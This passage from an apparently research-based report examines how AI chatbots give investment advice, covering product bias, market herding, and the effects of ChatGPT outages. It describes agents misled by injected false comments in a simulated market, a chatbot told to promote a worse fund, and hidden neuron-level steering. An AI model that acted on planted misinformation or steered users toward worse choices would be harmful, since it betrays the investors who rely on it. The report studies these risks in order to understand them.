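| Prompts written by | Compared with | Average share in risky assets | Wealth at 60 |
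|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 3.5 points lower | 4.1% lower |
| People with low financial literacy | People with high financial literacy | 2.4 points lower | 4.1% lower |
| People who had never asked AI for financial advice | People who had | No significant difference | 5.7% lower |

The model recommended fewer stocks to women and people with low financial literacy, and lower savings to people new to AI advice, so all three groups ended up with less.

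To see how much of the gender gap came from the model, the researchers added labels such as "I am a man" at random to prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender. The label alone accounted for about a third of the gap in recommended stocks, and differences in what men and women wrote accounted for the rest. The label's effect is only a little over one percentage point, but there is no good reason for it.

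These differences concern how much to put in stocks, not which products to buy, so they are a separate problem from product bias. MIT Sloan (2026) suggests in a press release that people may need help asking better financial questions. The researchers tested a long academic prompt with full details of the person's finances and the economy. It improved the advice on spending, but the recommended portfolios stayed broadly the same. So the wording of a question about savings may affect the recommended investments less than the choice to ask about savings in the first place.

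### What people ask when the subject is stocks

The largest collection of real questions comes from China. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.7 million stock-related queries from the first half of 2024 on one of the country's largest AI platforms.

Users typically began by asking for something simple, such as stock recommendations or a view of the market, according to CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets*. Those who kept going asked narrower questions about a company's accounts, the effects of a news event or how competitors compare. Forty percent of users asked only one question, and 8.5 percent asked more than twenty.

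Product bias probably matters most for that first question. Someone who later asks about a particular company's debts has already chosen the company, so the model can only influence what they think of it. Many people who ask once and leave may therefore get a list of stocks without the analysis that could make them doubt it.

HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact* reports that 77.6 percent of queries asked the model to combine or interpret information, 44.5 percent asked it to find information, and 38.8 percent were broad requests to learn what was going on. One query could count in several groups. Only 3.3 percent asked for a summary.

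Answers also affected later questions, as users were more likely to ask about a measure such as return on equity after an answer had mentioned it. The researchers don't claim that this makes anyone a better investor. The finding suggests that a model could steer people's attention towards certain companies in the same way, but they didn't test that.

Famous companies have a further advantage because users sent more queries when the media covered company announcements. Some users therefore already have a well-known company in mind, and a chatbot that discusses only that company makes it more prominent, even though the chatbot didn't choose it.

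The data contain only stock questions, so we can't use them to measure how often people ask about stocks rather than savings. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) gave randomly chosen Americans up to five minutes with an AI assistant to discuss inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back. The conversations changed planned and actual spending, so there is also randomised evidence that people act on financial advice from AI.

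### "Which stocks?" and "how should I invest?"

The index funds in these results are very different from the portfolios in *AI managed household portfolios*, the daily-pick study, where ChatGPT 5.0 put nearly a fifth of the money into Nvidia. Different models are unlikely to be the main reason, because the daily-pick study also covered ChatGPT 5.2, which runs on the model that gave the representative sample its savings advice.

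The questions probably explain most of it. For example, a model can't answer "Which stocks will beat the market?" with an index fund, so it has to name particular companies.

A chatbot asked "How should I invest my savings?" can answer without naming a product. It can start with building an emergency fund or paying off debt, then recommend a type of fund rather than a brand. If it does name a product, the one it is most likely to name will often be diversified, because much of the writing on personal finance gives a broad index fund as the standard answer.

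Parts of this explanation have better support than others.

| Claim | Closest evidence | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose of a question changes what models favour | Nine models ranked the same eight assets for different purposes, and Bitcoin's average place ranged from 1.2 to 6.1 | A controlled test, but of types of asset rather than companies |
| People who don't name a stock are mostly told to buy funds | About 90 percent of buy recommendations in such cases on Mezzi, according to Gupta | Observed in real conversations, but users chose their own questions |
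| Requests for market-beating stocks produce concentrated portfolios | Daily picks from several chatbots | Observed repeatedly, but with no savings question for comparison |
| The same person would get a diversified answer to one question and a concentrated answer to the other | Comparison between separate studies | Inferred |

Nobody seems to have tested the last claim directly, although it would be easy. Researchers could give one model the 952 descriptions of people's finances, once with each of the two questions, and compare the HHI and top share of the two sets of answers.

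After Mezzi changed its system prompt to ask the model for specific tickers, users bought more funds. So having to name investments doesn't seem to be enough to make models recommend a portfolio of risky technology stocks. The user probably has to ask for stocks, or for unusually high returns.

If this is right, people who already want to pick stocks are the most exposed to concentrated picks. A chatbot could still protect some of them by mentioning index funds as an option.

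### Is it harmful to send everyone to the same index fund?

Giving one fund 54 percent of recommendations is product bias, but it probably helped most of Mezzi's users, because the alternative was often individual stocks.

VTI won't suit everyone. It contains only shares, so it is a bad place for next year's house deposit. It also contains only American companies. Models don't seem to correct for this often, since GPT-5.2 mentioned international stocks in 12 percent of its answers to the representative sample. If millions of people follow the same advice, they will all have the same gap in their portfolios.

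Gupta worries more about the long run. He uses the term "mode collapse" for models giving everyone the same advice, and thinks it will be harder to deal with in finance than elsewhere, partly because many people buying the same investments could affect prices. He suspects that the preference for Vanguard comes from Reddit, where Vanguard funds have a large following. This is plausible but untested. If he is right, the advice is good only because hobbyists happened to write many sensible posts, and the fund that the next model recommends most may not be as cheap or as broad.

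Baldinger says in 中金在线's *7万次对话实证研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on her work, that her paper is mainly about how persuasive the models are, not how much good they do. She adds that a change of model or provider could lead to worse results for investors. Choukhmane says in the same report that the quality of advice could change if many companies try to get information about themselves into the training data.

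An index fund can also be a bad choice. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the researchers instructed a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64 to 34 percent. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

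## Whether shared recommendations move trading and prices

If chatbots send millions of people to the same few stocks, their advice could affect the whole market as well as individual clients. The feared chain has five steps:

1. Chatbots give many people similar advice.
2. Those people buy the same things.
3. Their purchases push up prices.
4. The rising prices attract articles and posts.
5. Later models learn from that text and recommend the same stocks even more strongly.

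A CFA Institute opinion piece on attention bias warns that portfolios may drift towards crowded stocks without anyone deciding to buy what everyone else is buying.

Good evidence supports the first two steps. Several models favoured the same companies in the audit and in the daily picks, and purchases on Mezzi changed when the platform rewrote its assistant's instructions. Evidence for the third step is indirect, because researchers have linked ChatGPT to trading and volatility across thousands of stocks but not to the price of a stock it recommended. The fourth step happens even without chatbots, because journalists have always written about rising shares.

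Nobody seems to have tested the fifth step. ChatGPT 5.0 favoured Nvidia much more than the audited models had, which is consistent with that step, but Nvidia would have become famous even without chatbots.

### How much money could reach one stock

The money that reaches a stock depends on how many people ask a chatbot and how many of them do what it suggests. Suppose *N* people invest *m* dollars each in a year. A fraction *a* of them ask a chatbot for stocks, and a fraction *f* of those follow the answer. If the chatbot puts a share *s* in one company, and the same people would otherwise have put in a share *b*, then

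$$\text{extra money} = N \times a \times f \times m \times (s-b)$$

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. In this example, 50 million investors have 2,000 dollars each, the recommended share for Nvidia is 19 percent, and investors would have put 7 percent of their money there anyway.

| Ask a chatbot for stocks | Follow the answer | People who follow | Extra money for Nvidia | Share of a 5 trillion dollar company |
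|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 1 million | $240 million | 0.005% |
| 20% | 20% | 2 million | $480 million | 0.01% |
| 40% | 50% | 10 million | $2.4 billion | 0.05% |

Even the amount in the last row is tiny compared with Nvidia's value. But the followers in the first row invest 2 billion dollars in total, and if chatbots sent 19 percent of that to a company worth 2 billion dollars, the 380 million dollars would equal 19 percent of the company's value. The chatbots' preference for giant companies therefore probably limits the effect on prices, although it is bad for a client's diversification. Advice to buy a broad index fund, which many Mezzi users received, spreads the money even further.

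Timing matters too. The same sum will move a price more if it arrives in one morning than if it arrives over a year.

### Trading after ChatGPT's release

Toghrul Aghbabali, who wrote the CFA Institute piece, also studied trading data with Kee Chung and Sahn-Wook Huh. According to UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift*, they estimated how much an AI system could help a non-expert understand each company's financial filings. They then checked whether trading changed more after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 for companies where AI could help a lot, usually those with long and complicated filings.

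For those companies, order imbalance rose, particularly among retail investors. Order imbalance is

$$\frac{\text{purchases}-\text{sales}}{\text{purchases}+\text{sales}}$$

so 70 purchases and 30 sales give 0.4, while 50 of each give zero. A larger imbalance in either direction means that more people are on the same side. The effect was stronger for good news than for bad.

As with the Mezzi data, comparing two groups controls for changes that affected both equally, but not for events that mainly affected companies with complicated filings. The university's account, which was written by an AI according to a note at the end, also omits effect sizes, so the increase could be large or trivial.

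Aghbabali's article for investment professionals presents the result as crowding, but the university's account is much more positive. Trading costs fell and short-term volatility became more stable. Informed trading, or trading by people who know more than others, also fell, which could mean that ordinary investors had caught up.

### What happens when ChatGPT stops working

Much else changed in the markets after 2022, so a sudden loss of access to ChatGPT is a better test than a comparison of years. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) used 21 full outages of ChatGPT, lasting 16 to 390 minutes, during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024. For each stock, He compared every five-minute interval of an outage with the same time of day on the previous five trading days, excluding days with another outage. The final sample has about 1.56 million such intervals from 2,340 stocks.

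The trading data don't identify retail investors, so the study infers which trades are theirs from the price. Brokers often fill retail orders away from the exchanges, at a fraction of a cent better than the public price. According to *The Buffett Effect* (2026), which uses the same method, this identifies about a third of retail volume and may sometimes misclassify a purchase as a sale.

| Measure | While ChatGPT was down |
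|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | 5.6% lower |
| Number of retail trades | 6.3% lower |
| One-sidedness of retail orders | No significant change |
| Swings in the balance of retail orders | Larger |
| Variation in stock returns explained by one common factor, within industries | 14.1%, compared with 20.8% |
| The same for the whole market | 11.4%, compared with 17.0% |
| Price impact of trades | 15% lower |
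| Volatility within five minutes | 9% lower |
| Company-specific volatility | 12.1% lower |
| Market-wide volatility | 27.5% lower |

Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes retail investors' beliefs more alike. Their mistakes then push many stocks in the same direction instead of cancelling out, and no investor can diversify that risk away. Regulators including the IMF and the Bank of England had already warned about this kind of herding.

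The drop in retail trading is good evidence that people use ChatGPT when they trade. The known causes of the outages, such as software bugs and power failures, had no obvious connection to the stock market. The drop remained when the study excluded company news, major economic announcements and short outages, and retail trading did not fall significantly on the day before an outage.

The evidence for herding is weaker. The most direct measure of herding, how one-sided retail orders are, didn't change significantly. The market-wide results also look too large. It is hard to see how a drop of about 6 percent in retail trading could have cut market-wide volatility by more than a quarter.

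The 21 outages may have fallen on calm days, when stocks move together less and volatility is lower whether or not ChatGPT is working. The 1.56 million observations don't solve this problem, because all the stocks share the same 21 outages.

### Herding or better information?

Two people who read the same accurate report will often make the same trade, and that can be good for the market. One way to tell good information from herding is to check the price afterwards. It should stay where the traders pushed it if they knew something useful, and move back if they overreacted.

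In normal periods, heavy retail selling predicted slightly lower prices over the next few minutes, but the pattern had reversed after three days. This overreaction seemed weaker during ChatGPT outages, although most of the differences were significant only at the 10 percent level. Product bias mostly concerns buying, and the paper says that outages made no significant difference there. Yet the results presented in June 2026 include one significant difference for buying. After three days, returns were lower following heavy buying during an outage than following heavy buying at other times. If anything, this suggests that people bought more wisely with ChatGPT.

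Another outage study reached a more favourable conclusion from similar facts. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025), also reports lower trading volume and price impact during outages. The researchers interpret the lower price impact as a sign of a drop in informed trading, because a trade usually moves the price more when the trader is likely to know something. They also found that trading with AI makes stock prices more informative in the long run. Singapore Management University reports that volume did not fall until about 30 minutes after the outages began, so people probably use ChatGPT for research rather than to place orders.

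WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes further evidence that ChatGPT gives investors better information. Researchers used ChatGPT to judge the tone of 19 years of company earnings calls. Short sellers, who bet on falling prices and tend to be sophisticated, were already trading in line with those judgements before ChatGPT's release. After the release, retail investors' trading moved closer to the judgements too.

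Chatbot use may both bring information into prices and introduce shared errors, and the balance could change as more people use the same models. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which both effects grow with wider use. In its data, companies more exposed to ChatGPT had larger gains in market efficiency after its launch, and those gains peaked after about ten and a half months.

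Access to a chatbot can also make individual portfolios more diversified. Xiaoxue He cites work by Even-Tov and colleagues finding that, during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, investors' holdings became more correlated with one another and their portfolios became more volatile.

### A simulated market dominated by one model

Real markets don't yet show what would happen if one model did most of the trading. To study this, Ross, So and colleagues, again including Andrew Lo, simulated a market with a single stock in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026).

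The stock's true value starts at 100 dollars, jumps to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and drops to 90 after two thirds. Some traders buy and sell at random. The others are AI agents, and in each run they all use the same model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. An agent sees the current price, recent prices, its own cash and shares, and a noisy estimate of the true value, then chooses how many shares to buy or sell. After each round, the price changes according to

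$$P_t = P_{t-1} + \delta\,\frac{\text{purchases}-\text{sales}}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of traders and δ is larger in a thin market, where a given order moves the price more.

The researchers raised the AI agents' share of the market from zero to 100 percent, with one model running all the agents, and the price followed the true value more closely at every step. With only AI agents, the average gap between the price and the true value was about $1.33 for Gemini, $1.69 for Haiku and $2.10 for Sonnet. Gemini's gap was the smallest because it placed the largest orders when the price was wrong.

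The researchers then had all the agents read eight false comments in every round. The comments claimed that the estimate of the stock's value was 25 to 30 percent too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. This time, the price became less accurate as the share of AI agents rose. With only AI agents, the average error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Sonnet's orders moved the price in the right direction 42 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for Haiku and 68 percent for Gemini.

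Both results depend heavily on what the agents are told. In the first test, they receive a fairly good estimate of the stock's true value, which no household has. In the second, they all receive the same wrong information for the whole run. When the stock is worth 120 dollars, an agent that believes the comments would value it at 92 to 96 dollars, so the setup almost guarantees a large error. The simulation also has no professional investors, who in a real market would limit the error by buying the underpriced stock.

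The simulation provides little evidence about product bias because it has only one stock, so the agents can't all favour the same stock over others. Each run also used only one model, so the researchers didn't test whether a market split between three models would be safer.

### Hedge funds that use AI

The best evidence against herding comes from professional investors. In *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026) used regulatory disclosures, labour market data and descriptions of funds' strategies to identify funds that invest with AI. They found that the returns of AI hedge funds moved together less than those of other hedge funds.

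This finding probably doesn't apply to households. The study covers AI investing since the early 2010s, long before ChatGPT, so many of the funds must have used other kinds of AI. Hedge funds can also build their own systems and buy their own data, and they have a strong reason to avoid trades everyone else is making. A household usually types a short question into the same app as millions of others. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 2 to 4 percentage points a year higher than those that didn't, while other kinds of investment company gained nothing. The paper attributes the advantage partly to the hedge funds' AI specialists, which households lack.

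Hansen and Lee (2026), economists in the Federal Reserve system, repeated classic herding experiments with language models. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), the models copied others less than human subjects did and relied mostly on their own information. That is reassuring about herding by imitation, but chatbot users can end up with the same stocks without copying one another if they receive the same answer. The survey found no study that applies the standard measures of herding to AI agents trading in live markets.

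### Do several models give independent opinions?

A cautious user might ask three chatbots and buy only what most of them recommend. If each is right 60 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 65 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right 60 percent of the time, the same as a single chatbot.

In *Unanimously Bullish*, Zhang (2026) collected daily "buy" and "sell" calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large stocks, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. All three models made a call on the same stock on the same day in 189 cases. All three calls were "buy" in 97.0 percent of the cases in calm markets and 95.6 percent of those after the market had fallen.

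Their errors had an average correlation ρ of 0.96. The equivalent number of independent opinions is

$$\frac{3}{1+2\rho} = \frac{3}{1+2\times 0.96} \approx 1.03$$

so asking all three was hardly better than asking one. The majority was right 59.9 percent of the time, compared with 60.1 percent for the average single model.

This comparison probably overstates how alike the models are. Zhang doesn't count "hold" as a call, so it leaves out any day on which one model recommended "buy" and another "hold". "Sell" made up 27.5 percent of all DeepSeek's calls, but almost none of its calls in the 189 cases. The correlation is also high partly because three models that nearly always recommend "buy" will be right or wrong together, whatever their reasons.

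Ross and colleagues found a lower but still substantial overlap. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each answer explained by the gap between price and value. Averaging what remained across models would reduce its variance from 0.021 for one model to about 0.010 at best, however many models were added. Averaging three models would cut the variance by about a third, compared with two thirds if the models were independent.

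More capable models behaved more alike. Sharing a developer made no significant difference to how alike two models were, so users can't assume that chatbots from rival companies will give independent opinions. However, the 21 pairs in this comparison all come from the same seven models, and some of the shared behaviour may be a sensible reaction to price trends or analysts' views.

Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) found that more disagreement between leading models reading the same news led to more trading, including by retail investors. But different models can still move total orders in the same direction. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) gave several families of models the same facts about six events, then added one favourable and one unfavourable opinion. The opinions changed which families traded, but made every family trade less on average, and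 the families' effects on total orders mostly reinforced one another. In an earlier test with news about a company's financing, the families' reactions offset each other and total orders barely changed.

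## Attempts to reduce the bias, and to create it

The cheapest remedy is to ask the model to be less biased. Zhi and colleagues tried four short additions to their prompts on a sample of 1,000, with 200 prompts for each of the four asset classes and 200 for whole portfolios:

- step-by-step reasoning ("let's think step by step");
- an instruction to treat each group fairly;
- an instruction to answer questions quickly;
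- a role ("You are a fair recommender system").

They repeated each question five times and compared the Gini index by amount with its value without the addition.

| Model | Step by step | Fairness instruction | Quick answers | Fair role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | −0.03 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | +0.01 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | −0.17 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
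| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.09 | −0.07 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Qwen-Plus | −0.05 | −0.06 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.02 |

The index fell by only 0.02 on average, from about 0.94. The fairness instruction helped most, but nearly all of its effect came from four models. DeepSeek's index rose whatever the researchers added.

The test probably didn't give the remedies a fair chance. If the audit's ban on explanations stayed in place, a model told to think step by step couldn't write out the steps. "Treat each group fairly" is also an odd way to ask for a wider choice of shares, since a model could easily take "group" to mean women or ethnic minorities.

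It is also unclear which answers served as the baseline. The 120,000 responses are exactly enough to test four remedies on six models with 1,000 prompts, each repeated five times (although the results cover seven models), so the answers without a remedy presumably came from the main audit. If Zhi and colleagues used all the audit's answers, rather than only those to the same 1,000 prompts, the baseline included many more rarely named products, and the index could have fallen even if a remedy did nothing.

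### Is a lower Gini index better advice?

A lower Gini index doesn't guarantee more varied advice, because the index also falls when a model stops naming rare products. Zhi and colleagues don't report the top products' share of recommendations after the remedies, so we can't tell whether Gemini recommended Apple and Vanguard less often or just named fewer obscure products.

More variety isn't always good for the client, for example if it replaces a cheap index fund with a more expensive one. A more useful test of a remedy would compare how often Apple appears in answers to requests for small companies before and after applying it.

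Giving chatbots specific requests seems to work better than asking them to be fair. In the daily-pick study, chatbots recommended less volatile portfolios when asked for a beta close to 1. Web search helps only partly, since it made portfolios less concentrated but often more similar across clients.

### Repairing a portfolio before the client sees it

A company that offers AI advice can also check each portfolio with ordinary software. *BiasMix-Finance* (Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.3 70B. The models divided money among 16 exchange-traded funds for three types of investor. Each request contained a nudge towards a bad habit, such as a strong preference for technology or gold.

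The software compared the model's draft with five limits.

| Limit | Conservative | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly volatility | 6% | 10% | 14% |
| Average fund fee | 0.20% | 0.30% | 0.40% |
| HHI | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Largest holding | 25% | 35% | 45% |
| Largest sector | 30% | 40% | 50% |

If the draft broke a limit, the software replaced it with the closest portfolio that broke none. Apart from a small penalty for risk, this means choosing the weights *w* that satisfy every limit and minimise

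$$\sum_i (w_i - d_i)^2$$

where *d* is the draft's weight for each fund.

One of the published drafts shows what this involves. For a conservative investor, the model put 60 percent into AGG, a broad American bond fund, and 15 percent into SPY, an S&P 500 fund. Another 10 percent each went to LQD (company bonds) and IEF (government bonds), and 5 percent to XLP (makers of everyday goods). The HHI is

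$$0.60^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.10^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.405$$

The HHI limit of 0.12 is equivalent to 8.3 equal holdings, so a portfolio needs at least nine funds to pass. The table shows the closest portfolio that meets the limits on HHI and the largest holding, ignoring the other three limits.

| | Draft | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| AGG | 60% | 25% |
| SPY | 15% | 14.4% |
| LQD | 10% | 10.6% |
| IEF | 10% | 10.6% |
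| XLP | 5% | 6.8% |
| Each of the other 11 funds | 0% | 3.0% |
| All bond funds | 80% | 46% |
| All stock funds | 20% | 51% |
| HHI | 0.405 | 0.12 |

These two limits would move a cautious client from one fifth in shares to one half. The volatility limit would presumably reverse some of that, but it couldn't restore the original mix, because the menu has only three bond funds and any portfolio with more than about 56 percent in them has an HHI above 0.12. The HHI limit treats AGG as a single risky bet, although the fund owns thousands of bonds.

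The repair limits concentration within each portfolio, but it can also increase concentration across clients by making their portfolios more alike. Another draft for a conservative investor put everything into AGG. Under the same two limits, it becomes 25 percent AGG and 5 percent in each of the other 15 funds. The two drafts had 60 percent of their money in common, and the repaired versions have 78 percent.

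In the full test, 67 percent of drafts broke at least one limit. The rate ranged from 48 to 86 percent, depending on the model and on whether it gave one answer, criticised its own draft or chose the best of five. After the repair, no portfolio broke a limit, and the calculation took about 0.06 seconds. The models look worse in these numbers than they were, because half of all failures were drafts for conservative investors. Every one of those drafts failed, and Kukreja and colleagues acknowledge that few sensible-looking portfolios fit the conservative limits.

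They describe the corrections as small. The median correction was equivalent to moving about 5 percent of the money from one fund to another, but that includes the third of drafts that needed no correction. In the example above, the correction moves 36 percent of the money.

The checks don't account for taxes, trading costs or anything about the client except a risk category. They also can't correct a preference for particular companies' products, because the researchers chose the 16 funds. SPY easily meets the fee limit, even though cheaper funds track the same index.

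### Changing one neuron

*Your AI, On a Dial* describes a way to change a model by adjusting a single neuron. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, and a neuron is one position in such a list. The researchers add a fixed amount to the neuron's value at every step while the model reads and writes, without changing the prompt or the rest of the model.

The researchers first looked for neurons where a small change had a large effect on the model's preference for "buy" over "sell". They then measured how changing each neuron by different amounts affected the answers for one group of companies, and checked whether the same amounts worked for another group. They chose the neuron with the smallest error to control the model's preference.

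They used the 427 companies from the earlier test of balanced evidence, with equal numbers of invented reasons to buy and to sell. A model's overall stance is

$$\pi = \frac{\text{buy answers} - \text{sell answers}}{\text{buy answers} + \text{sell answers}}$$

so 0 means that it says "buy" half the time.

| Model | Stance before | Stance after | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.58 | −0.01 | 29.6% |
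| Llama 4 Scout | +0.62 | −0.03 | 32.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | +0.10 | +0.01 | 21.1% |

Two other models, Gemma 4 12B and Mistral Small 24B, were already close to neutral. The adjustment did little damage to other abilities, changing scores on seven general and financial tests by at most 1.6 percentage points.

Qwen's answer had been "buy" in 79 percent of cases, and almost every answer that changed went from "buy" to "sell". DeepSeek's results are less reassuring because a fifth of its answers changed but its proportion of "buy" answers fell by only about 4 percentage points, so most of the changes must have cancelled out.

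A neutral average doesn't show which companies the model favors. If a model always bought the larger half of the companies and sold the smaller half, its stance would be 0. According to the paper, the dial can't target particular companies, sectors or asset classes, so it doesn't fix product bias.

Adjusting the model towards selling can still change which stocks end up in a portfolio. In a test covering 29 weeks, Qwen read headlines about the market and each sector, then decided four times whether to buy each stock. The 100 stocks with the most "buy" answers formed the portfolio. Without the adjustment, so many stocks tied for the top score that much of the selection was random. Adjusting the model towards selling broke many of these ties. But the stocks that kept a high score may have been the ones the model was already biased towards, in which case the portfolio would reflect that bias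 more than before.

Some of the adjusted portfolios had better risk-adjusted returns than 95 percent of random ones. This is weak evidence of skill because the period was short, the researchers tried several settings, and they left out trading costs.

The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, so ordinary ChatGPT users can't apply it. Even a company with that access would have to recalibrate it for each task. Qwen needed an adjustment of −11.4 for the simple buy-or-sell question but −34.4 when it searched through companies' earnings calls first. In the earnings-call task, the adjustment also led the model to search for and cite more bad news. A company could presumably reverse the adjustment to encourage buying, and nothing in the prompt would reveal it.

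### Telling a chatbot to promote the worse fund

A system prompt is a much easier way to create a bias. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports the experiment with two index funds, in which steering reduced correct choices from 64 to 34 percent. Of the 3,700 participants, 2,300 chose a fund, and the others played human advisers or represented a bank.

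Each investor first decided how much of 100 units of play money to put into an index fund in each of six periods, and could later exchange the proceeds for real money. Only then did they see the fees of two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and 9 percent of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3 percent. If *x* is the amount per period, the final value is proportional to

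$$(x - \text{purchase fee})\times(1-\text{final fee})$$

For someone who invests 45 units, this gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 with A and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with B, so A is better. For someone who invests all 100, it gives 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B, so B is better. The two are equal at about 66.7 units. Market returns affect both funds identically, so the better provider depends on the amount invested, not on how much risk the investor likes.

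The researchers randomly told the chatbot, based on GPT-5 mini, which provider to promote. They gave it no arguments to use.

| Source of advice | Correct choices when the advice promoted the better fund | Correct choices when it promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary person paid to promote a fund | 80.1% | 48.8% |
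| Professional adviser paid to promote a fund | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7 percent chose correctly. The chatbot therefore helped people about as easily as it harmed them. The same model could also identify the better fund, picking it in 99 percent of 1,000 trials when the researchers simply asked for it.

The chatbot also misled people who would have chosen well alone. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 88 percent chose correctly without advice, but only 48 percent did when the chatbot promoted the worse fund. Without advice, many of them probably just picked the fund with the lower percentage fee, which happened to be right for large amounts, so they may not have had a firm reason to resist the chatbot's recommendation.

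The chatbot was clearly more persuasive than ordinary people. The comparison with professionals is less certain because only 200 investors talked to a professional, and the difference was not statistically significant when the advice promoted the worse fund.

Greubel and colleagues told investors that the bank's representative could earn a bonus depending on their choice, but not which fund would trigger it, so a suspicious investor couldn't tell which fund the advice favored. This vague disclosure didn't help, but a specific one, such as "the bank earns more if you choose provider B", might have worked better.

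A shopping experiment suggests that even clear labels may not be enough to counter a chatbot's steering. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search engine or a chatbot. A fifth of the books, picked at random, were sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 61.2 percent of the time when a chatbot promoted them, compared with 22.4 percent under ordinary search placement, and "Sponsored" labels made no significant difference. People may be more careful with their savings than with a book, though the steered-fund results aren't encouraging.

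The stakes in the fund experiment were also low. Choosing the wrong provider cost someone who invested 100 units about 2 percent of the fund's final value, and the fees were deliberately confusing. It might be harder for a chatbot to sell an obviously expensive fund to someone investing their pension.

### Instructed and unintended bias

Product bias can occur without anyone intending it. In the audit, the researchers wrote the prompts and didn't tell the models to favour any company, so the preference for Apple must have come from training. In the fund experiment, by contrast, the advice favoured whichever provider the instructions named, and changing one line reversed it.

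A company can delete a bad instruction from the system prompt, and an inspector who sees the prompt can find it. When a preference comes from training, there is no such line to delete.

If a bank's chatbot keeps recommending the bank's own fund, a customer can't tell whether the bank told it to or the model already favored that fund. An inspector could run the same model without the bank's instructions and compare the answers, but would need the bank's cooperation to see the instructions.

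### Advertising in ChatGPT

Companies can already pay to appear next to ChatGPT's answers about money. According to Marketing Brew's *OpenAI is allowing financial services brands into the ChatGPT ads pilot*, OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026 with adults on the Free and Go plans, and later let some financial companies advertise. Marketing Brew saw ads for the broker Robinhood and for BestMoney, a comparison site.

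Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals* reports that in April OpenAI added a statement that it no longer blocks ads by default in conversations that involve financial advice. A spokesperson said such ads would appear only in limited circumstances.

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, allow American advertisers that OpenAI approves case by case to promote deposit accounts, brokerages and other investing services, financial planning and several kinds of loan and insurance. The list of permitted products doesn't mention individual shares or cryptocurrencies, and the policies ban ads for alternative investments such as gold bullion. Financial ads outside the United States need special approval. OpenAI doesn't place ads in conversations that reveal serious financial hardship.

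OpenAI tells advertisers that its system chooses ads partly based on the context and intent of the current conversation, and it lets them describe the conversations where their product might be relevant. Someone who asks where to keep an emergency fund could therefore see an ad for a savings account beside the answer.

Advertising on ChatGPT is growing quickly. MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 100,000 advertisers of all kinds by late October, up from 60,000 two weeks earlier. The effect on financial products still looks small. At one company, the owner of BestMoney, the ads bring in over 1% of finance conversions (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT ads drive over 1% of BestMoney owner’s finance conversions*).

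An ad beside an answer differs from a paid recommendation inside it. OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems, are clearly labelled and don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and that advertisers can't shape or rank them. There seems to be no documented case of anyone paying a major chatbot's provider to have it name a particular investment in an answer. Zhi and colleagues raised paid ranking as a possibility in 2025 but didn't find any.

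Outside researchers could partly test OpenAI's statement. Plus and Pro accounts have no ads, so researchers could ask the same questions on free and paid accounts and check whether advertisers appear more often in the answers from free accounts. They would have to use the same model on both, since a difference between models could otherwise look like the influence of advertising.

### What regulators require

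Existing rules mostly concern firms that give regulated advice. Greubel and colleagues review them for the European Union and the United States.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious. This notice doesn't tell people whose interests the AI serves. The Act bans manipulative AI only when strict conditions are met, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't expressly include personal investment advice.

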